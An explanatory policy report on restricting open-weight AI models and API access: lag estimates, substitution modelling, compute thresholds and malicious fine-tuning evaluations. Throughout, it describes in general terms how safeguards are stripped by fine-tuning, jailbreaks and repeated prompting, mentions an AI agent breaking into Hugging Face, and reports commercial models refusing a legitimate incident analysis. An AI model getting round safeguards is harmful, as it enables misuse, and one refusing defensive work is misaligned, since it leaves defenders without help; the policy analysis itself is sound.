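# Restricting open-weight AI models and API access: what enforcement would require

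## How model weights and API access spread capabilities

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces by training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Others keep them on their own servers and sell use of the model over the internet. Some governments and researchers want to limit both kinds of access to the most capable models because they fear that such models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A policy that limits how many people or states can obtain a capability is called nonproliferation. It can aim at delay, which postpones wide availability by some months, or at lasting denial, which keeps the capability from misusers for as long as it remains dangerous.

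### Weights, access and safeguards

A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its weights a little at a time until its outputs improve. The leading models have each cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, which is why much of the policy debate is about who holds them.

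An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer or its chosen hosts. Outsiders use a closed model through a chat application or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the provider's servers and receive answers. In debates about restriction, "API access" usually covers any use over the internet in which the weights stay on the provider's servers.

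Many people call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that many releases described this way leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Outsiders can still change the model, which matters more for misuse.

The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which is further training that alters the model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. A clinic can fine-tune a general model to draft medical notes, but someone else can fine-tune the same model to stop declining requests for harmful help, which removes one of its safeguards. Developers build some safeguards into the weights, chiefly by training the model to decline certain requests. Providers add other safeguards on their servers by filtering requests and answers and monitoring for suspicious patterns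 of use.

A provider that serves its model through an API can log what users ask, refuse requests, suspend accounts, fix a weak safeguard for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for the UK government, the developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public, because people can strip out the safeguards and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026).

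Offering a model only through an API also gives its developer incomplete control. Users find jailbreaks, prompts that get round the safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, points out that customers who fine-tune a hosted model through its API can override its safeguards too. Customers can also train another model on the hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation. Attackers might also steal the weights. Nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by December 2025, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that data centres may be unable to keep out the best-resourced attackers.

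### The life of a model file

Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power. The developer owns the chips or rents them from a cloud company, which can in principle refuse the job or report it. The developer can also leave hazardous material out of the training data, one of the few safeguards that still work reasonably well after the model's weights are published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that removing harmful examples can block malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added later, though useful abilities may suffer. A model trained this way can still work with dangerous information that a user gives it.

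Next the developer tests what the model can do. If it plans to publish the weights, testing the model with its safeguards in place will mislead it, because outsiders can remove them. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to fine-tune their own model to bring out the most harmful things it can do, and to base the release decision on the result. Until a copy leaves the developer's control, the developer can still decide against release, and a government with the legal power can order it to withhold the model.

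The developer then serves the model, publishes its weights, or does one after the other. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access and opened an API, and it published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Developers normally publish weights by uploading them to a hosting site such as Hugging Face, GitHub or ModelScope, which can refuse the file or put conditions on downloads. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, uploaded Kimi K3 to Hugging Face in late July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and the file takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

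A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer a file of that size in about three and a half hours. After that, copies exist where the developer cannot see them. The hosting site can delete its own copy, which hinders casual users but does not remove copies already downloaded. Network operators, which carry the traffic, can block the address of a site that keeps offering the file.

Some people who have a model's weights will modify them. Researchers have undone safety training with a small number of harmful examples. They have also defeated state-of-the-art methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Only one skilled team has to do this work since, as Tse and colleagues observe, it can upload the altered model for people who could not have altered it themselves. A hosting site can take that version down, and a cloud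 company can cut off a customer who rents its chips to modify models this way. Licence terms are less effective. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet Chinese military users allegedly worked with its models, Özcan and colleagues report.

A model's size limits who can run it more than who can download it. Kimi K3 is free to download but far too big for most people's computers, and Ollama, a popular tool for running models at home, offered it only through the cloud, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* (2026). Many users of the largest open-weight models will thus use them as they would a closed model, on the servers of a company that could log or refuse their requests or suspend their access. People with enough chips of their own don't need such a company. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might oversee models in use, says that a model on a customer's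 own machine, cut off from commercial services, leaves "no shared monitoring substrate at all". Only the chip owner and the user can then intervene, and they are often the same person. Running smaller models this way is already common. Vicens (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, that researchers had found thousands of servers running open models outside the big platforms' controls, and hundreds of cases where someone had removed the safeguards.

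### The worry about misuse

The argument for restriction is that a capable model could give people who want to cause harm the expertise they lack. Few people know how to break into a hospital's network or produce a dangerous pathogen, and hardly any of them want to do it. An API provider may notice misuse and cut off the user's access, but no provider monitors people who run the weights themselves, and a government that later discovers the danger cannot recall the copies.

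Cyberattacks are the more immediate case. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), models began that year to complete hacking tasks that typically require ten years' experience, whereas in 2023 they could do apprentice-level work. In April 2026 AISI measured some of its largest jumps so far in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by some months, and they are cheap to run. In AISI's simulated attacks on a corporate network, one long run cost about $85 with the closed models used for comparison, an estimated $46 with Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which got less far. On narrower tasks the DeepSeek model occasionally refused to help, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

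Defense One (2026) reported in August that Julie Merz, a researcher at Anthropic, expects that within a year attackers will lock the computers of every rural hospital and city council at once and demand payment. She made this forecast on social media, and AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the forecast and the AISI results are weaker evidence than the cost figures.

Biological weapons are the more serious risk. In AISI's tests, models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. These tests measure only the advice models give, and building a weapon takes more than advice. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, argued in a July 2026 statement that a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon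 quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Software companies, by contrast, can respond to an attack by releasing a patch. Stephen Casper and colleagues write in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) that developers and government testing institutes now regard a major attack of either kind as a credible concern.

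It is harder to say how much publishing a model's weights adds to the danger. Analysts call this marginal risk, meaning the increase over what existing models and other tools already make possible. A release that only repeats what people can get elsewhere adds little, although a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Tse and colleagues also think that misuse of the largest open-weight models will mostly be limited to well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial hardware and expertise. As of mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they thought it rash to take that as evidence of safety.

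People often confuse preventing misuse with two other reasons for restriction. Some officials want to keep a rival state from matching their country's AI. Amodei fears authoritarian governments with superior AI more than misuse, but he considers open weights irrelevant to that threat because the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army. Other people fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and resist correction. Tse and colleagues leave this out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. The distinction matters in practice because a policy against misuse must keep a capability from individuals and small groups anywhere in the world, which a policy against a rival army need not do.

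### Why people want open weights

Most users choose open-weight models for ordinary reasons. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, names lower costs, data privacy and greater control as the reasons organisations adopt them. A hospital can run a model on its own machines, so no patient records go to an outside company. The supplier cannot suddenly change the model or discontinue it. People who speak languages that large developers neglect, or who lack a reliable internet connection, can adapt a model to their needs.

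Researchers need model weights for work that an API does not allow, such as some studies of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. AISI's Model Transparency team relies on weights for part of its research. Security teams can adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own systems to look for flaws or respond to an attack.

Companies press the competition argument hardest. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter defending open-weight models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*; Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined them, although most of their own models are closed, but Anthropic did not. The signatories also argue that closed models are not inherently safe, since outsiders can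 breach or misuse them. Amodei agrees with much of this and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He disagrees that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and wants tests before release to settle the question. Both sides have a financial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips on which open-weight models run and Anthropic competes with those models.

### The NTIA report of 2024

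The US government had weighed these benefits and dangers two years earlier. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, compared three options in *Policy Approaches*, a chapter of its 2024 report on powerful models with widely available weights. The government could restrict publication for certain classes of model, monitor the field while building the capacity to respond, or accept and even promote openness. NTIA noted that publication might spread weapons capabilities, because open weights reach people who could neither build such a model nor jailbreak a closed one, and because altered versions can be shared as easily as the original. But restriction would hamper research and might push investment and talent abroad. If other countries kept publishing, the risks would persist whatever the United States did.

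NTIA's *Recommendations* did not find enough evidence on marginal risk either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to monitor the risks, compare the evidence with set thresholds, and step in if the risks came to substantially outweigh the benefits. The steps NTIA kept open included requiring licences before release, limiting public use of certain models to a provider's servers, and ordering hosting sites not to carry restricted weights. NTIA acknowledged that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

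The agency also told officials to track the time between when a capability appears in closed models and when it appears in open-weight ones, which it called the "policymaking runway". It reasoned that restrictions work best during that interval because a capability may be impossible to remove completely once it has appeared in an open-weight model.

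## Setting the goal: months of delay or lasting denial

The runway that NTIA described ends when someone releases an open-weight model that matches the closed one. Delay and lasting denial are both attempts to postpone that release, but they require very different powers.

A policy of delay succeeds if misusers get the capability later than they otherwise would have and someone uses the extra months to strengthen defences. If a leak occurs in the eighth month, defenders have still had seven months to prepare. Lasting denial works only while misusers have no way to get the capability, and one published copy can end it permanently.

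The difference between delay and lasting denial depends on how long defenders need to prepare. If they need three months to patch the software flaws that a new model can find, a four-month delay protects them as well as lasting denial would. If they need five years, as they might against an engineered virus, the same delay still leaves them exposed for more than four and a half years. This is why the argument for lasting denial relies so heavily on the threat of biological weapons.

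### The case for lasting denial

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a prominent version of that argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their strategy also covers deterrence between great powers and economic competition, but the nonproliferation part is about misuse. They argue that even rival states share an interest in keeping terrorists away from AI that could engineer bioweapons or hack critical infrastructure, so they borrow three measures from the control of weapons of mass destruction.

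The first is compute security. Governments would track high-end AI chips much as they track fissile material, by monitoring shipments, checking inventories and using chip features that report location. The second is information security, which would protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft. The third is safeguards. AI companies would detect and refuse malicious requests, the way firms that make synthetic DNA screen orders for known pathogens.

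The safeguards depend on information security, because a thief who copies a closed model's weights escapes the provider's monitoring. Publishing the weights defeats both measures and leaves only compute security to restrict the capability. Compute security would then have to cover the chips that run a model as well as the much larger clusters that train one. A government that wants lasting denial of a capability therefore has to prevent publication too, including by developers outside its jurisdiction.

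### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind this plan. She agrees that advanced AI could make massively harmful attacks easier, that some people will attempt them, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she thinks trying to prevent wide access indefinitely would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

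Her objection rests on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers the best models at any given time. A fixed-capability target covers any model that reaches a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid, even if better models exist. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so a government that tracks the frontier has only a few enormous projects to follow. But a government that restricts a fixed capability has more developers, chips and users to watch every year, because that capability keeps getting cheaper to match. Misuse is a fixed-capability problem, since a model that can help a novice make smallpox remains dangerous after better models overtake it.

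Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, which states could secure and track. Toner changes the comparison by imagining a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors have to suspect anyone with a large enough plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of it. Nuclear technology did not develop that way. With AI, she writes, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done only a couple of years later on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip. The research group Epoch AI similarly reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year (*Open-weight models*). That finding is about general performance, and a particular dangerous skill could take longer to reach small models.

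In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms improve training efficiency about sixfold a year. If that rate holds and the price of compute stays the same, the cost of training a model to a given capability will halve in less than five months. A capability that takes a $100 million training run today would cost about $17 million after one year, $2.8 million after two and $0.5 million after three.

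The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement. With a threefold yearly improvement, the same run would still cost $3.7 million after three years, and the cost would take nearly five years to fall to half a million. Those two extra years matter a great deal if the goal is delay, but they only postpone the difficulty if the goal is lasting denial.

The calculation leaves out costs that may fall more slowly, such as those of staff, data and failed experiments. A newcomer also has to learn techniques that the leading companies may keep secret. A criminal group with half a million dollars could well lack the people to carry out a training run. The average rate of improvement also may not apply to a specialised skill such as troubleshooting virology experiments, especially if the relevant training data is hard to get.

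Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Chips get cheaper, and developers can save money by distilling a stronger model or fine-tuning an open-weight one. Most importantly, a group may not need to train its own model. Once any developer publishes suitable weights, everyone else pays only to download and run them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. So for most misusers, the date when suitable weights are first published matters more than the date when they could afford to train a model themselves.

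### Toner's case for a limited delay

Toner still favours limited measures to lengthen what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. During this period, society can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. She considers it valuable that companies keep frontier models private and that openly available equivalents follow only months or years later. Forecasting also helps, because people can start to prepare before the capability arrives.

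She does not reject the three measures proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues either. Export controls cannot stop someone from putting eight graphics chips in a basement, but they can more realistically limit how many organisations build clusters with hundreds of thousands of leading chips, where new capabilities first appear. A measure can therefore be useful for a frontier target even if it is hopeless for a fixed-capability one.

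Toner admits that her approach may fail. AI may advance too quickly, organisations that run critical infrastructure may be too slow to change, or someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Supporters of lasting denial can fairly reply that these are the cases they worry about. She answers that a denial regime would grow more invasive and less effective every year, so it cannot serve as a dependable fallback. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how fast defenders can work and partly about whether lasting denial is feasible.

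Some of the disagreement is only apparent. When Toner presses people who advocate nonproliferation, she often finds that they want to delay open releases by a year or two, stop China from stealing US models, and give defenders time. That is close to her own position. But she reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting nonproliferation to last indefinitely.

### How far open-weight models trail

The baseline for any policy of delay is the lag that exists without it. Epoch AI measures this lag with an index that combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely over that period. Open-weight models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but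 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B for a time scored level with the best closed model.

In May 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at four months. For each day from January to late May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. Their test for catching up was lenient, since an open-weight model only had to come out ahead in at least 5 per cent of estimates made by resampling the benchmark scores. If they had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months. The increase from three months to four is within the uncertainty of the first estimate and coincides with a change of method, so it is weak evidence that the gap widened.

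For misuse, the lag in cyber capabilities matters more than the lag on a general index. In its July 2026 tests, AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as a closed model released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model from November 2025. AISI gives the result on longer attacks less weight because it tested models on fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

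Later measurements are in the same range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published in November, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed Anthropic model from June.

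When the frontier is moving fast, models only a few months apart can differ greatly in strength. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar finding for the larger Kimi K3.

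A misuser, however, only needs a model good enough for the attack, which may not have to be the best one. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, but the interval they describe fits the independent measurements.

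Public benchmarks can make the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. An open-weight model that has caught up on a well-known test may still be worse at carrying out a real intrusion.

Unreleased models can bias the estimate in the same direction. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and companies sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The measured lag is four months, although the capability had existed for seven. Defenders benefit from the three months before release only if the company warns them or gives them early access.

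Some errors make the lag look longer than it is. AISI did not tune the open-weight models for maximum performance, and it thinks its tests slightly underestimate their abilities. In October 2025, Epoch AI had too few results to score some of the newest open-weight models, so the gap probably looked larger then than it was.

All these estimates also describe past gaps, since researchers can measure a gap only after an open-weight model has closed it. AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that closed models had made that spring. It also warned against applying its cyber results to other capabilities, so a government worried about biological weapons cannot assume it has four to seven months.

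### The earliest publication decides

A ban on publication lengthens the lag only if nobody else publishes first. If several developers can build a model with a given capability, that capability becomes public when the first of them releases one. This can be called the weakest-link rule, because the least restrictive developer or country sets the date for everyone.

Suppose a US lab would publish a model in month 4 and a foreign lab would publish one with the same capability in month 6. A permanent US ban on publication would delay public access to the capability by two months. A ban that expired at the end of month 6 would achieve the same delay. If the foreign lab would instead publish in month 3, the US ban would cause no delay. And if a second US lab planned to publish in month 5, the government would have to restrain both US labs to get the two-month delay.

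A Chinese lab, Moonshot, has already released a stronger open-weight model than gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025. In the data behind Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 and gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8. A US ban on releases at the level of gpt-oss-120b would not have denied that capability to a user who could download Kimi K2.6. The ban would have delayed access only if an American developer had been about to publish a model stronger than any foreign open-weight model.

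The sum holds the foreign date fixed, but a ban might change it. A foreign developer that relies on American weights or distils American models might slow down if it lost access to them. A ban might also give foreign developers new customers and a stronger reason to publish. The gain could therefore be larger or smaller than two months. To estimate it, a government would need to know how much foreign developers depend on American ones.

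Publication is also only one way to get a capability. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lists others: independent development, theft, leaks, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, and releases by foreign or competing developers. A given group can act as soon as one of these routes succeeds. If each route has a constant chance of succeeding at any moment, as Commey assumes, the success rates of independent routes add up.

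Suppose a group has four such routes, and each would take two years on average. The group can then expect to succeed by one of them after six months. If a government closes one route, the expected wait rises to eight months. Closing two raises it to a year, and closing three to two years. Each closure adds more time than the last. A policy of delay can be worthwhile even if several routes stay open, but lasting denial requires closing all four.

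### Whom withholding delays

A restriction also slows people who would use the AI model for defence. Commey builds a mathematical model to work out when this harm outweighs the benefit. Commey divides the people affected into three groups: sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, who can look for a substitute; opportunists, who mostly use what is easy to get; and defenders, such as the many organisations that maintain software.

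Commey then compares four policies. The developer can keep the model under controlled access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish at once with safeguards, or publish at once with minimal restrictions. Controlled access corresponds to lasting denial, and the head start corresponds to delay. For each policy, Commey adds up the benefits of access and subtracts the harm from attacks, giving less weight to later effects. Commey also subtracts a one-time penalty for publishing the weights, because nobody can recall them.

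The inputs include how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes, how much opportunistic misuse publication would cause, how much safeguards deter misuse and hinder legitimate work, and how quickly selected defenders turn access into protection. Commey chose the values for illustration rather than measuring them. In the baseline case, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, and defenders take about 1.43 years.

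If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it has one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). At the baseline rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, 61 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of defenders would have a substitute after one year of restriction. Immediate publication would have given the other 39 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of defenders access. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publication helps defenders more.

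Commey finds that restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. They could easily do so, because a criminal group can steal weights or buy access under a false name, while a hospital's security staff must follow the law and the hospital's purchasing rules. Safeguards on hosted models can also obstruct defenders. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's response team asked commercial models to analyse the attack records, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey acknowledges that one incident is not enough to estimate how often such refusals occur or how long they delay defenders.

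Even if attackers can find substitutes for a restricted model faster than defenders can, that alone does not justify publishing it. Opportunists have almost no substitutes under restriction, so publication gives them nearly the full benefit of the model. Whether to publish depends on how many opportunists there are, how much harm they would do, and how much more protection defenders would produce with the model.

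In the baseline case, a head start followed by publication ranked first, slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Controlled access ranked third, and publication with minimal restrictions was clearly worst. The best head start lasted 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating that figure as a recommendation because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum.

Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, the head start in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These figures are shares of the combinations tried, not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 32.3 per cent of combinations when Commey widened the range of inputs and in 7.7 per cent when Commey narrowed it.

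The conditions under which each policy does best are more informative. Controlled access was best in only 2.5 per cent of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2 per cent in the highest quarter. It did worse when sophisticated attackers found substitutes quickly. A supporter of lasting denial could reasonably assign irreversible harm a far larger social cost than Commey did, and a large enough cost makes controlled access preferable however quickly attackers find substitutes. The model can't be used to check whether that cost is right, because the social cost of a catastrophe is one of its inputs.

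A head start helps only if defenders finish deploying protection before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. With Commey's baseline rates, a representative defender would manage this within a six-month window about 60 per cent of the time. In a less favourable example, where defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, the chance of success in a one-year window is only 11 per cent, and extending the window indefinitely would barely improve it.

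### Opportunists, criminals and states

Commey groups organised criminals with states because both can pursue substitutes, but a regime would affect them differently. A state with a strong AI industry can develop the capability itself, and its intelligence services may be able to steal it. Once a hostile state has an adequate model, withholding another does not take that capability away and may leave domestic defenders worse off. In that situation, Commey finds control justified only if the misuse and irreversible losses it prevents outweigh what defenders lose.

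Organised criminals are more exposed to restrictions because few of them could train a leading model. They depend on stolen or resold access and on the models that developers publish. The weakest-link rule applies to them, because closing an American source delays them only until a foreign developer publishes an adequate model. By then they may be able to rent the chips to run it. A delay of a few months could still prevent many thefts, particularly if software companies use the time to fix the flaws that the criminals would have exploited.

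Opportunists may give up when misuse takes effort. Few could assemble the 64 or more AI chips that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3, for example. A barrier that a skilled group could get past in an afternoon may deter many opportunists, at least until someone shares an altered model that is small and easy to use. In the baseline, Commey assumes that removable safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse, but nobody has measured the real share.

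The value of a barrier that stops only some attackers also depends on the type of attack. If safeguards stop six out of ten would-be fraudsters, they prevent roughly 60 per cent of the fraud, which most governments would consider a success. Suppose instead that ten people would try to make a pandemic weapon, each with a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent, and it falls to about 19 per cent if the barrier deters six of them. That more than halves the risk, but a government seeking lasting denial would still have to stop the other four.

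## Deciding which models need permission and testing them

A government that wants to restrict dangerous models must first decide which developers need permission before they publish. Most models aren't dangerous, and if the rule covered all of them, regulators would struggle to pick out the few that are from all the paperwork. The rule therefore needs a trigger, a property of a model that obliges its developer to seek permission. Existing rules mostly use the amount of compute used in training. The alternative is to test what the model can do.

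### Counting training compute

Compute has practical advantages as a trigger for requiring permission. A developer can estimate it before training begins, a cloud company can check the figure against the chips it rented out, and nobody has to agree on what counts as a dangerous skill. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an early paper in favour of such rules, pointed out that developers were reaching higher capabilities through ever larger training runs. It also recommended that regulators update their thresholds and use other measures alongside them.

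The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it places extra duties on the developer. The US AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration rescinded that May, set its threshold at 10^26. Developers needed a licence to send the unpublished weights of models above that threshold to many countries. Neither rule required permission to publish weights, but a rule that did could use either threshold.

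The higher number looks doubtful given figures Anthropic released in December 2026. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A 10^26 trigger would have left those models unexamined. McCandlish warned of the same gap and said that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. He thinks the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

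McCandlish did not say which models fell below 10^26. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic could still have used more than that for Mythos and Fable, its strongest models. If so, the higher threshold would have covered the models that worried the US government most in 2026. Outsiders cannot check, since the leading companies usually keep their training compute secret. A regulator using a compute threshold would need the power to make companies disclose it.

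Open-weight models can fall below even the lower threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU threshold.

Any fixed threshold also catches less as training becomes more efficient. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 15 months and 10^24 in a little over two and a half years. A regulator who wanted to keep restricting that capability would have to lower the threshold at the same pace, and every cut would bring in more developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the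 end of 2028, compared with 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI concluded from a similar forecast that regulators would have to handle many models or raise the threshold over time.

Raising the threshold makes sense if the goal is delay. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that this rule would cover 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, which one agency could plausibly handle. But as the frontier advances, a moving threshold stops controlling older capabilities, whether or not anyone has built defences against them.

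### Adding a capability trigger

A capability trigger covers a model based on what it can do, regardless of how much compute its developer used. It therefore suits distilled models better than a compute trigger does, because they can acquire some of a stronger model's abilities with little compute. However, someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule requires it to be tested. A small company may not have the staff to do this, and a developer that wants to avoid review has a reason not to test thoroughly.

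Cheaper measurements could serve as a first screen. The statistical method of Ho and colleagues puts models on a single scale even if nobody has run them on the same benchmarks, so a regulator could call in any model above a given score for further testing. Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies use this measure to set common limits on their progress. In response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. A model could therefore become much better at hacking while its pretraining loss stayed the same. Overall benchmark scores have a related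 weakness, because two models with equal scores may differ greatly in virology.

A sensible rule would combine the triggers. The AI Act already partly does this, because the European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP that it judges equally capable. A publication rule could require a short screening test for every model above 10^25 FLOP and a full test for those that show worrying skills. The regulator could also require tests of smaller models that score unusually well or that a developer distilled from a covered model.

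Modified versions need their own rule. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that changes someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This exempts ordinary users, but also anyone who strips out a model's safeguards, since that takes a tiny fraction of that amount. A regulator could hardly test every altered copy, so it has to judge the original as though someone had already altered it.

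### Testing a model that outsiders will modify

For a model meant for open release, the regulator should write down the task that worries it, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen, and the score that will count as too dangerous. It should do this before anyone sees results, so that a developer cannot argue for a higher limit afterwards. Testers then train the model to stop refusing requests and fine-tune it on material relevant to the task, as a capable attacker would. They connect it to tools such as a web browser, because a model that can look things up and try again will do better than one that answers from memory. They also run the same tests on models that anyone can already download. The difference in scores gives a rough idea of how much risk releasing the new model would add.

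OpenAI did most of this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats, gave the model access to a web browser, and trained it on the tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

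OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to what the company calls High capability, which in biology means roughly that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below High capability in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach that level, even when the testers used the company's own training technology.

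The other question was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

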